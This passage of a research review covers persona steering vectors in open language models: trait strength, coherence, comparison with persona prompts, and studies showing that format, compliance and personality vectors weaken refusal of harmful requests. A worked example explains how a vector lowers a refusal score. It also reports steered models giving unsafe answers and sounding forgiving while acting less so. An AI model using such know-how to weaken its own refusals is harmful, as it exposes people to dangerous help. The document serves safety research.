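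The results differed for other emotions. Joy started at 2.57, because the model's output was already fairly cheerful, peaked at 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30, and then fell to 3.83. Surprise never rose. The results may also somewhat overstate how well steering works, since the researchers chose an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 that had responded better than the standard model in early tests.

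In an example from Diallo and colleagues, steering changed the facts of a story as well as its tone, although they describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. Without steering, a 1980s family ate spaghetti and watched television together. With the anger vector at 0.2, the children wore hand-me-downs, the mother couldn't afford a washing machine, and the father spent the evening drinking beer. This doesn't matter in fiction, but a similar shift in a factual answer could introduce errors.

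If the steering strength keeps rising, the trait eventually fades. Bas and Novak tested strengths from 1 to 20 in Llama 3.1 8B and found that trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths, then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest strengths, and text that barely makes sense can't express much character. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B's answers became less varied, its stated reasons stopped matching its final choice, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. They suggest that strong steering pushes the activations outside the range the model normally uses.

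Vectors made from more examples can work at higher strengths. When Bas and Novak steered a model towards a vegan persona, the trait score peaked at a lower strength with a vector from a small dataset than with one from a larger dataset, probably because the larger dataset leaves less noise in the vector. Across the 50 behaviours, how well a vector worked had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how strongly the two sets of examples used to make it differed.

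How far steering can raise a trait before the text loses coherence depends on the trait and the model. Jin and colleagues made ordinary steering vectors by subtracting averages, and recorded the highest trait score each one reached while average coherence stayed at 75 or above. In Qwen3-8B, that score was 89.9 for sycophancy but 3.3 for evil. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 63.6 and 4.7.

Their own method lets a designer choose a target trait score instead of a steering strength. They first train a small network that takes a description of the trait and computes a steering vector suited to the current activation, instead of adding the same vector every time. This alone raised the highest evil score Qwen3-8B reached while staying coherent to 71.5. They then measure the trait score at a range of settings and pick the one that should give the target score. For a sycophancy score of 40, the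 setting was 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma-3-4B.

When Qwen was steered toward sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, its answers to new questions averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Individual answers could still miss the target, and some targets were unreachable. Of the 28 combinations of seven traits and four targets, the measured curves covered 22 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Optimism had only one reachable target in each model, perhaps because the models were already optimistic without steering.

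Coherence also needs checking on new questions, because an engineer who tests a steering strength on the same questions used to choose it is likely to overestimate coherence. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest settings that kept coherence at 75 or above on one set of questions, then tried them on another. In Llama, coherence stayed above 75 for only one of the three main traits.

### Steering compared with a persona prompt

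Bas and Novak compared steering with a plain prompt that told the model who it was and then asked the question. Their 50 behaviours ranged from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie and Albert Einstein. They made the steering vectors with the persona pipeline and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. These were the average trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B in four of the five categories:

| | Steering | Persona prompt |
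|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. For instance, steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A model playing Marie Curie has to bring up radium at the right moment. A vector that makes it sound more like a scientist doesn't achieve this, but putting her name in the prompt does, because the model can attend to the name as it writes. For a grumpy shopkeeper, this suggests putting the shop, its stock and its history in the prompt and using the vector only for the mood.

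Even for personality traits, prompting may be the better choice overall. Steering's lead was only three points, and across all behaviours its average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Its relevance score was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. The steered model's answers often drifted from the question and just displayed the trait. These averages cover all trials, so if they include trials where steering was too strong, the loss of quality at a well-chosen strength would be smaller.

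The ranking of categories is also uncertain. In the same paper's test of different steering strengths, the familiar types and the style cues reached the highest trait scores, and personality traits peaked lower. But in the comparison with prompting, personality traits ranked well above the familiar types. Bas and Novak don't explain the difference.

Few other studies help show whether steering changes tone better than prompting does. Diallo and colleagues did not give their readers a prompted version to rate, and Jin and colleagues compared their method only with other forms of steering. The case for steering over prompting therefore rests more on finer control than on better results, because an engineer can adjust the steering strength more gradually than the wording of a prompt.

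### Which styles work, and in which tasks

Steering vectors seem to work best for features that run through a whole text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, they searched for the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective.

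Steering usually gives every token the same push. This suits formality, which can affect almost any word, better than rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines. But this difference doesn't explain why emojis worked well only in Qwen and onomatopoeia only in Llama. An engineer therefore can't assume that traits that steer well in one model will steer well in another.

A steering vector that works on short questions may fail in real tasks. Subbiah and colleagues made and tuned their vectors on questions such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them on 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Second-person writing and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. The researchers scored the new tasks with a different judge model and scale, which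 may explain some of the difference. Still, a designer should test a persona on the kind of task it will perform.

Combining vectors weakened the traits further. With two vectors, every method that Subbiah and colleagues tried lowered the average trait score by more than 15 points compared with using one. In Llama, removing the overlap between the vectors before adding them gave the smallest loss, 15.7 points, but coherence was only 56.0. Averaging normalised vectors at layer 20 lost 22.7 points but kept coherence at 87.6. With four vectors, most methods produced summaries and emails that showed none of the traits.

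The averaging method keeps the text coherent partly because it steers each trait less. For n normalised vectors u₁ to uₙ, it computes

h′ = h + λ(u₁ + … + uₙ)/n

Each of the n trait vectors gets a strength of λ/n, so going from two traits to four halves the strength of each. The engineer can raise λ to compensate, but then has to check coherence again.

### When the prompt overrides the vector

Frising and Balcells found that a description in the prompt could cancel the effect of steering entirely. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score for each Big Five trait. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in character, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the scores for each trait.

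Researchers tested the extraversion vector by giving the model ten statements, five outgoing and five reserved, and asking it to choose the five that suited it best. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's choices shifted in steps from reserved statements to outgoing ones. But when the prompt also described an outgoing character, the model chose statements that matched the description at every strength they tried. An engineer therefore can't assume that a vector will override a conflicting persona prompt.

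In open-ended writing, the same vectors seemed to have very little effect. Frising and Balcells read the steered answers to questions about a difficult decision or an unhappy customer and saw minimal change. They didn't score these answers, so they may have missed small effects. They also steered only at the last token of the prompt, so the effect may have faded as the answer went on.

Their choice of direction may matter too, because regression directions resemble the probes that *The Steerable Self* found unreliable for steering. In that comparison, adding the difference between two averages raised judge scores for Big Five traits by about 25% at the best layer, but removing a trait's direction from the activations had no reliable effect. The weak results in open-ended text may therefore come more from how the vector was made and applied than from a general limit on steering personality.

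### When tone and action come apart

A steered model can also pass a test of tone and still act differently from how it sounds. Sun and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B play economic games so they could compare the reasons it gave with its decisions in dollars. They made vectors for altruism and forgiveness with a version of the persona pipeline, and a judge model rated how altruistic or forgiving each answer was.

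In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a strength of 3. Steering also changed its language. The word "kind" appeared about once per answer at a strength of 3 and almost never without steering. At −3, its answers mentioned "utility" more often.

The altruism ratings and the payments matched less well in the Apology Game, where the model has previously cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay back. A strength of 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. Oddly, steering away from altruism at strengths below −2 made the model offer more money in two of the games, although the ratings didn't clearly show this.

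Steering with the forgiveness vector sometimes made the model's tone more forgiving but its actions less so. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much money to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers told the model that this player had previously returned nothing. As they increased the steering strength, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It talked about rebuilding confidence and offered around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player and point out what it could gain by investing.

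In another game, the other player had taken more than a fair share, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Its choices again became less forgiving while its ratings rose. Sun and Zhang kept the steering strength within 3 in these tests to avoid incoherent answers, so incoherence is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The way they made the vector is a better explanation. They prompted the model to "emphasize forgiveness and second chances" and computed the vector from activations averaged over whole responses. Most of the tokens in a response explain the decision, and only a few state it. The vector may therefore capture how a forgiving person talks much better than what a forgiving person does. The same judge model selected the examples for the vector and rated the results, so any bias toward forgiving language would have affected both.

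The amount of money is also an imperfect measure of forgiveness. Someone who has forgiven a business partner might still start again with a small sum, and human raters might not call that unforgiving. The study covers only one small model, so it shows that tone and action can diverge but not how often they do.

A reluctant persona could have the same problem, since a judge that scores only reluctance could give a grudging answer and a disguised refusal the same score.

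## Does a change of style change what a model refuses?

Changing a model's style can change what it refuses, but the size of the effect differs widely between models. In one study, steering three models to answer in a data format made them refuse fewer harmful requests. In another, steering towards personality traits raised one model's average unsafe-answer rate from about 3% to 62% but left the rates of two other models almost unchanged. Neither study tested a steering vector for tone alone, such as humour or formality.

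### Steering towards a format

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, examined how steering a model for a harmless purpose affects its safety. They steered three open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, with two kinds of vector. A compliance vector makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests. A JSON vector makes it answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read (for example, {"fruits": ["apple", "pear"]}).

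Both vectors worked as intended. JSON steering raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 and from 69% to 81% in Gemma. Compliance steering lowered false refusals from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma, and it also raised a general score for answer quality. A developer who tested only for usefulness would have had no reason to reject either vector.

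The researchers then gave the models harmful requests from SorryBench, a benchmark that measures refusal. These are the shares of requests that each model refused:

| | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 70% | 53% |

JSON steering tests a style edit more cleanly than the compliance vector does. The JSON vector comes from pairs of prompts that ask the same question with and without an instruction to use JSON. Format is part of style, and this contrast has nothing to do with harm or refusal, so a drop in refusals is a side effect. The compliance vector comes from a contrast between accepting and declining, so it targets refusal itself. Results with the compliance vector still show that a vector made only from harmless requests can weaken refusal of harmful ones.

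In the JSON contrast, one prompt in each pair contains an extra instruction, so the vector may encode readiness to follow instructions as well as the JSON format. Comparing it with a vector made from another harmless instruction, such as a request to answer in French, would help separate the two.

Excessive steering strength is a less likely explanation, because the method adjusts the strength to each activation. With u for the normalised vector and z̄ for the average position along u of prompts that ask for JSON, the operation is

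h′ = h + (z̄ − h·u)u

If z̄ is 6 and an activation lies at 2 along u, the method adds 4; it adds nothing if the activation is already at 6. At the steered layer, the activation therefore ends up about as far along the JSON direction as a written request for JSON would normally take it.

The SorryBench figures are imprecise. The researchers sampled 100 requests from the benchmark when they tuned compliance steering. If the rates in the table also come from 100 requests each, a gap of up to about 11 points between two separate samples could easily be chance. The 15-point drop in Gemma is larger, the 10-point drop in Llama 2 is borderline, and the 2-point drop in Llama 3 is negligible. Using the same requests with and without steering would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

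The Llama 3 figures also depend heavily on the judge. The unsteered model refused only 25% of the harmful requests according to the table's small rejection classifier, but 86% according to a second judge that the benchmark's makers had trained for the task. With compliance steering, the second judge's figure fell to 30%, a much larger drop than the classifier found. Xiong and colleagues give no second-judge figures for JSON steering, so the classifier's change from 25% to 23% is weak evidence about whether the format affected Llama 3's refusals.

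A refusal classifier might also miss a refusal written in JSON. HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, avoids this problem because its judge model checks the answer for harmful content. JSON steering raised Llama 2's unsafe-answer rate from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 answers, which is too many to be explained by chance. This is the best evidence in the study that a format vector can weaken refusal. Compliance steering had a larger effect, raising Llama 3's rate from 2% to 38.5%. Both vectors also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompting.

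### Why the first few words matter

Xiong and colleagues think that steering weakens refusal mainly by changing how an answer begins. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer to a request is

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

An answer usually continues the way it opens, with an apology leading to a refusal and a helpful opening leading to help. The researchers adopt an earlier hypothesis that safety training acts mostly on the opening. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 95% of harmful requests and always continues the way it opened. If steering lowers that share to 80%, unsafe answers rise from 5% to 20%, even if the steering vector has no effect on the rest of the answer. Answering in JSON also changes the opening, because the answer begins with a bracket instead of the usual apology.

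To test this account, the researchers took 125 harmful answers that another model had written and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For both vectors, the difference was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then fell quickly.

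This pattern fits the account but doesn't prove it, because any change of format should show up most at the start of an answer. Both models were also given the same finished text, so after a few words of a harmful answer, both would probably predict more of the same. A more direct test would apply the vector only after the opening and see whether the model went back to refusing.

The researchers also plotted Llama 3's activations for the requests in two dimensions, where harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups. Compliance steering moved about 61% of the harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved about 58%. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a plot is only illustrative. The plot also matches the model's behaviour poorly, since the two shares are almost equal but compliance steering reduced Llama 3's refusals on SorryBench far more than JSON steering did.

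If a model's opening words affect whether it refuses, some tones are riskier than others. A cheerful persona that begins "Happy to help!" and a grudging one that begins "If I must" have both already agreed to the request, while one that begins "What is it now?" has not. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference affects refusal.

### Personas set by prompt and by steering

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personality profiles by prompting and by steering. They wrote 25 profiles using the Big Five traits. Ten set a single trait high or low, ten combined several traits, and one was neutral. The other four represented the Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and a mixture of the three.

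For prompting, the researchers described each persona in about 50 words. In a second version, they added five sample exchanges about everyday matters. For steering, they made a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and structure. They normalised the vectors and summed them for personas with several traits. They then added the result at eight layers, with a strength of 1, at every token, including those of the user's request.

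The models then answered about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, such as privacy and medical advice. The first column below shows the unsafe-answer rate with a neutral prompt, and the others show the average over the remaining 24 personas:

| | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
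| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Persona prompts raised the average rate in all four models, so prompting isn't a safe alternative to steering. Adding everyday examples lowered the rate a lot in Llama and Gemma but only a little in the Qwen models. In Llama, neutral examples without a persona gave a rate of 2.8%, slightly lower than with the neutral prompt, so the examples themselves may encourage safe behaviour.

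The prompted personas also ranked in a similar order of danger across the models, with correlations between rankings of 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Low conscientiousness, which the prompt described as careless and negligent, was the riskiest single trait in Llama and Gemma and the second riskiest in both Qwen models.

Steering affected the models differently. Persona rates ranged from 8.7% to 81.8% in Llama, but only from 9.5% to 11.7% in Gemma, where the neutral prompt's rate was 10.7%. In the larger Qwen model, they ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, around a neutral rate of 4.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal in the Gemma and Qwen models is robust to steering.

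However, Gemma's refusal rate may have stayed stable because the steering was too weak. A vector of length 1 changes a model's activations proportionally less when those activations are larger, and activation size varies between models. For this reason, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a paper on making steering safer, used different strengths for two sizes of Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues checked only Llama to see how strongly steering expressed the personas. If the vectors barely changed Gemma's personality, its stable refusal rate is little evidence of robustness.

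The smaller Qwen model did respond to steering, but mostly for a few personas. The competitive high-achiever persona reached 44.5%, and the reckless, hostile one reached 25.0%. Most of the others stayed below 10%, so the 9.4% average understates a serious failure in one persona.

These rates come from a judge model, Llama Guard 3. It agreed with the majority of three automatic judges on 90.5% of a sample of 1,500 answers, although it was one of the three. Three people also labelled 100 answers and mostly agreed with each other, but that doesn't measure how often they agreed with Llama Guard. Judge errors on this scale couldn't explain a rise from 3% to 62%, but they could affect differences of a few points, such as those between steered personas in Gemma.

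### The kind, organised persona

The most surprising result came from a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, which the prompt described as organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind. When prompted with this persona, Llama gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of harmful requests, close to the neutral rate of 3.3%. When steered towards it, Llama gave unsafe answers to 81.8%, the highest rate of any persona, compared with 66.2% for the mixed Dark Triad persona.

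The increase appeared in all eight areas of harm. Li and colleagues also inspected the steered persona's unsafe answers and found them coherent and on topic. That matters because the judge sometimes labelled garbled text as unsafe when it contained fragments of harmful material. They saw this mainly in the Dark Triad personas at high steering strengths.

This is an unintended side effect by the actor test, because an actor playing a kind, organised person would have no reason to help with something harmful. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors strengthen helpfulness so much that it overrides refusal. This is plausible because the default assistant persona is also kind and organised, so the examples used to build the vectors may also encode readiness to help.

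The careless persona changed in the opposite direction, from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered. Across all 24 personas, though, the evidence for a general reversal is weak, because the correlation of −0.37 between the prompted and steered rankings could be chance. A designer can't tell from a persona's safety when prompted whether it will be safe when steered.

The kind persona was dangerous in only some models. In Gemma, its rate was 12.3% when prompted and 11.5% when steered. In the larger Qwen model, its rate when steered was 1.5%, the lowest of any persona. The smaller Qwen model fell in between, with the rate rising from 7.5% to 23.5%.

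### Was the steering simply too strong?

Steering might look more dangerous than prompting only because it produces a more extreme personality. To check this, Li and colleagues matched the two methods for persona strength. They had Llama answer 50 harmless everyday requests as four personas: kind and organised, careless, Dark Triad and neutral. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the intended traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers then chose the steering strength whose scores came closest on average to those of the prompted personas.

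The best of the five strengths they tried was 1, the one they had already used. These were the unsafe-answer rates at that strength:

| | Prompt | Matched steering |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and organised | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Dark Triad mixture | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The steered personas only approximately matched the prompted ones. At a steering strength of 1, the average gap in trait scores was 0.22 points, but for the kind persona it was 0.41. A strength of 0.75 would have matched that persona slightly better, with a gap of 0.33. The researchers report the size of each gap but not whether the steered persona was stronger or weaker than the prompted one.

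Tests at several strengths make this mismatch a less likely explanation for the result. Li and colleagues steered five personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2, and the average unsafe-answer rate rose from 11.3% to 70.2%. The kind persona never had a lower rate than the careless one. At a strength of 0.25, the average rate was lower than with prompting, but the personas still ranked in almost exactly the reverse order. A ranking of only five personas is weak evidence by itself, but it counts against the idea that the reversal appears only when steering is too strong.

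Even when the two personas sounded equally strong, steering moved Llama's activations three to five times as far from their usual values as prompting did. The matched test shows that steering can be more dangerous than prompting at a similar level of visible personality, but the two methods did not disturb the model equally.

### What the geometry explains

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. A steering vector that points away from this direction should make unsafe answers more common. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar link in its tests.

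Each cosine similarity in the table below is for the vector that raises the trait, averaged over 17 of Llama's layers. Reversing the vector's sign steers the model towards the low end of the trait.

| | Cosine similarity with refusal | Unsafe answers, high end | Unsafe answers, low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
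| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The direction of a trait's vector relative to refusal predicts fairly well which end of the trait is riskier. The conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness vectors point away from refusal, and the high end of each trait produced more unsafe answers than the low end. The neuroticism vector points towards refusal, and its high end produced far fewer unsafe answers than its low end. The extraversion vector is almost at right angles to refusal, and the number of unsafe answers differed least between the two ends of that trait.

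But the geometry doesn't explain why the rates are so high overall. Steering Llama towards low conscientiousness raised its unsafe-answer rate to about nine times the neutral rate, although this should have made the model safer than no steering if only the refusal direction mattered. All ten single-trait personas had rates above the neutral one, averaging 53%.

Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the steering direction. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random steering directions weakened safety. Li and colleagues report no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the kind persona's 81.8% comes from its traits.

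The kind persona combines the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors, which have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, so the combined vector is also about 1.7 times as long as a single trait's. The extra length probably isn't the main cause, because each trait alone already produced a rate above 70%.

The explanation also holds only partly outside Llama. In the smaller Qwen model, the five similarities had the same signs but didn't explain the effects of combining traits. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the similarities as a first check on a particular model, then testing its behaviour.

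### Models that reason before answering

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a harmful request. Li and colleagues tested two such models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, with ten of the personas. When the persona prompts contained no examples, DeepSeek gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time and QwQ 23.3%. These rates are within the range for models that answer directly, so reasoning didn't prevent unsafe answers.

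The researchers then steered both models at a strength of 4. QwQ's rate averaged 9.3%, almost the same as its neutral rate of 9.4%, and varied little between personas. In DeepSeek, the kind, organised persona again had the highest rate, 60.0%. In a smaller test at a strength of 1, that persona's rate was 51.2%, compared with 33.8% for the careless persona, so the high strength doesn't explain why the kind persona was riskier.

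DeepSeek's neutral rate of 28.8% may be the model's usual rate on this test. Li and colleagues attribute it to the high steering strength, but the neutral persona has no high or low traits, so their formula gives no vector for the strength to multiply. The other personas averaged 21.7%. If 28.8% is the usual rate, steering made DeepSeek slightly safer on average, even though it made the kind persona much more dangerous.

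DeepSeek reasoned at greater length than QwQ but wasn't safer. Based on a search for certain phrases in the reasoning, QwQ more often recalled a safety rule or corrected itself, which might help explain its lower rate under steering. Phrase counts are a crude measure, though, and the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### From personality and format to tone

There seems to be no published test of whether a vector for humour, formality or politeness changes refusal. The closest evidence comes from the two agreeableness personas in *Persona Non Grata*. One is sympathetic, kind and warm, and the other is cold, unkind and harsh, much like a surly shopkeeper. These were their unsafe-answer rates:

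| | Warm, prompted | Warm, steered | Cold, prompted | Cold, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0% | 11.5% | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.0% | 40.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.3% | 3.3% | 47.8% | 3.8% |

Prompting for a cold persona produced more unsafe answers than prompting for a warm one in all four models, even though a persona less eager to please might be expected to refuse more often. A designer who writes "harsh and unkind" in a prompt may therefore get a model that is less safe as well as ruder. In Llama, steering towards either persona was riskier than prompting, whereas in the Qwen models steering produced fewer unsafe answers.

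Agreeableness is broader than tone because it includes cooperation and trust, which could affect refusal even if the model's manner stayed the same. Li and colleagues also set traits at their extremes, whereas a designer might want only a slightly dry tone. Milder steering would probably do less harm, but even at a strength of 0.25, the average rate for the five personas they tested in Llama was above the neutral rate.

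Another limitation is that both studies used open models. Xiong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues included newer and larger models, and steering had almost no effect on safety in several of these. It isn't clear whether this is due to better safety training, model size or weaker steering, so we can't tell from these studies what would happen in the largest commercial models.

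A persona vector can also reduce unsafe answers. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on flawed data using preventative steering, which applies the vector only during training. With a hallucination vector, the unsafe-answer rate on HarmBench fell from 61.0% without the vector to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The flawed data seems to have weakened refusal, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. These results don't show what the same vector would do if applied while a finished model is running.

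With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller, and their direction differed between safety benchmarks. In Llama, the unsafe-answer rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe requests in XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate started and ended at 48%, while the XSTest rate rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Even so, a designer who used only one benchmark could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about safety.

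The results may also be misleading because Li and colleagues tested only conversations with one request and one answer, while people talk to a character for many turns. The model might become more compliant as a conversation goes on, or it might start refusing more again as the persona fades.

The most important missing measure for a reluctant persona is false refusal, or how often it refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues report only how often the personas gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. In Llama, the steered persona with high neuroticism had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 8.7%. It might be good at recognising harm, or it might refuse nearly everything, and only tests with harmless requests would show which.

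## Why can a persona vector affect refusal?

A persona vector can affect refusal because a model represents both in the same activations. If the vector points partly against the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, adding it makes the model represent a harmful request as less harmful. In a study of six models, the size of this overlap predicted fairly well which steering vectors would weaken refusal. But removing the overlap typically undid only 15 to 25% of the effect on safety, so it explains only part of the effect.

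### The refusal direction

Researchers compute the refusal direction much as they compute a persona vector, by subtracting one average activation from another:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the request, just before the model begins its answer. Each layer gives a different candidate. Researchers keep the one that affects refusal most among those that hardly change how the model answers harmless requests.

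*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues (2024) reduced refusals of harmful requests by suppressing this one direction, and made models refuse harmless requests by strengthening it. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and observed how the models responded.

The direction probably encodes more than refusal, though. The two sets of requests used to compute it differ in topic and in the user's apparent intentions, as well as in whether the model refuses. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing the direction from Gemma 2 9B also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. They then trained a direction to control refusal with fewer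 side effects, and removing it lowered the score only to 56.7. Removing the trained direction did less damage in all seven models they compared, which suggests that the difference of averages picks up other things too.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, the first rising with how harmful a request seems and the second with how grumpy the model is. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0), and the vector for a grumpy persona is v = (−0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product:

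v · r = (−0.28 × 1) + (0.96 × 0) = −0.28

The persona vector is therefore mostly about grumpiness but points slightly away from refusal.

Suppose also that the model refuses any request that scores above 2 on r, and that a harmful request scores 3. Adding the persona vector at a strength of 4 changes the score to

3 + 4 × (−0.28) = 1.88

and the model answers. To prevent this, an engineer can subtract the vector's component along r before using it. With r normalised, the formula is

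v⊥ = v − (v · r)r

which here gives (−0.28, 0.96) − (−0.28)(1, 0) = (0, 0.96). The new vector adds just as much grumpiness but leaves the refusal score at 3:

| | Refusal score | Grumpiness added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 | 0 | Refuses |
| v at strength 4 | 1.88 | 3.84 | Answers |
| v⊥ at strength 4 | 3 | 3.84 | Refuses |

Adding a vector changes the refusal score by the strength times the vector's length times its cosine similarity with r. Even a small cosine can matter if the strength is high enough. At a strength of 3, the request in the example would score 2.16 and the model would still refuse it. A more blatant request with an unsteered score of 5 would fall only to 3.88 at a strength of 4, so as the strength increases, the model stops refusing borderline requests first.

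A persona vector can also increase refusal, which is a risk when designing a reluctant persona. If the vector were (0.28, 0.96), a strength of 4 would raise a harmless request's score from 1 to 2.12, and the model would wrongly refuse it.

Real models have no sharp threshold, and many more layers process the activation after the engineer changes it. The example shows how an overlap could affect refusal, but only experiments can show how large the effect is.

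### An audit of nine steering vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports the most direct test of this idea. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make nine vectors from multiple-choice questions, one each for sycophancy, hallucination, openness, corrigibility, a survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, awareness of being a text model, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

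Most of the nine vectors in the audit don't represent styles. Openness is a personality trait and sycophancy affects tone, but none of the vectors is for warmth, humour or formality. The audit is therefore evidence about steering in general and applies to tone only by analogy.

The models answered 100 harmful requests at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and a judge model labelled the answers. With plain requests, steering usually changed the unsafe-answer rate by less than 15 percentage points. The effects were much larger with two kinds of adversarial wording. Some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points, and others lowered it by up to 50. So a vector that looks harmless on plain requests may still make a model easier to manipulate.

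In the audit, reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect, whereas general damage to the model should weaken refusal whichever way the vector points. In *Persona Non Grata*, by contrast, steering Llama towards either end of a trait raised its unsafe-answer rate. Scores on two knowledge tests also mostly stayed within 5 points of the unsteered model's. The largest change was a 12.3-point rise in Qwen 7B, so damage is an unlikely explanation there too.

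To test whether the overlap with refusal could predict these effects, the researchers first measured how quickly each vector changed the unsafe-answer rate:

slope = (unsafe-answer rate at 1.5 − unsafe-answer rate at −1.5) / 3

A vector that took the rate from 10% to 40% across this range would have a slope of 10 points per unit of strength. For each model, they then fitted a straight line relating the nine slopes to the vectors' cosine similarities with r:

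slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r) + error

If the overlap matters, γ₁ should be negative, because vectors that point away from refusal should raise the unsafe-answer rate. The table gives R² for each line, the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine accounts for:

| | Plain requests | First adversarial wording | Second adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
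| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
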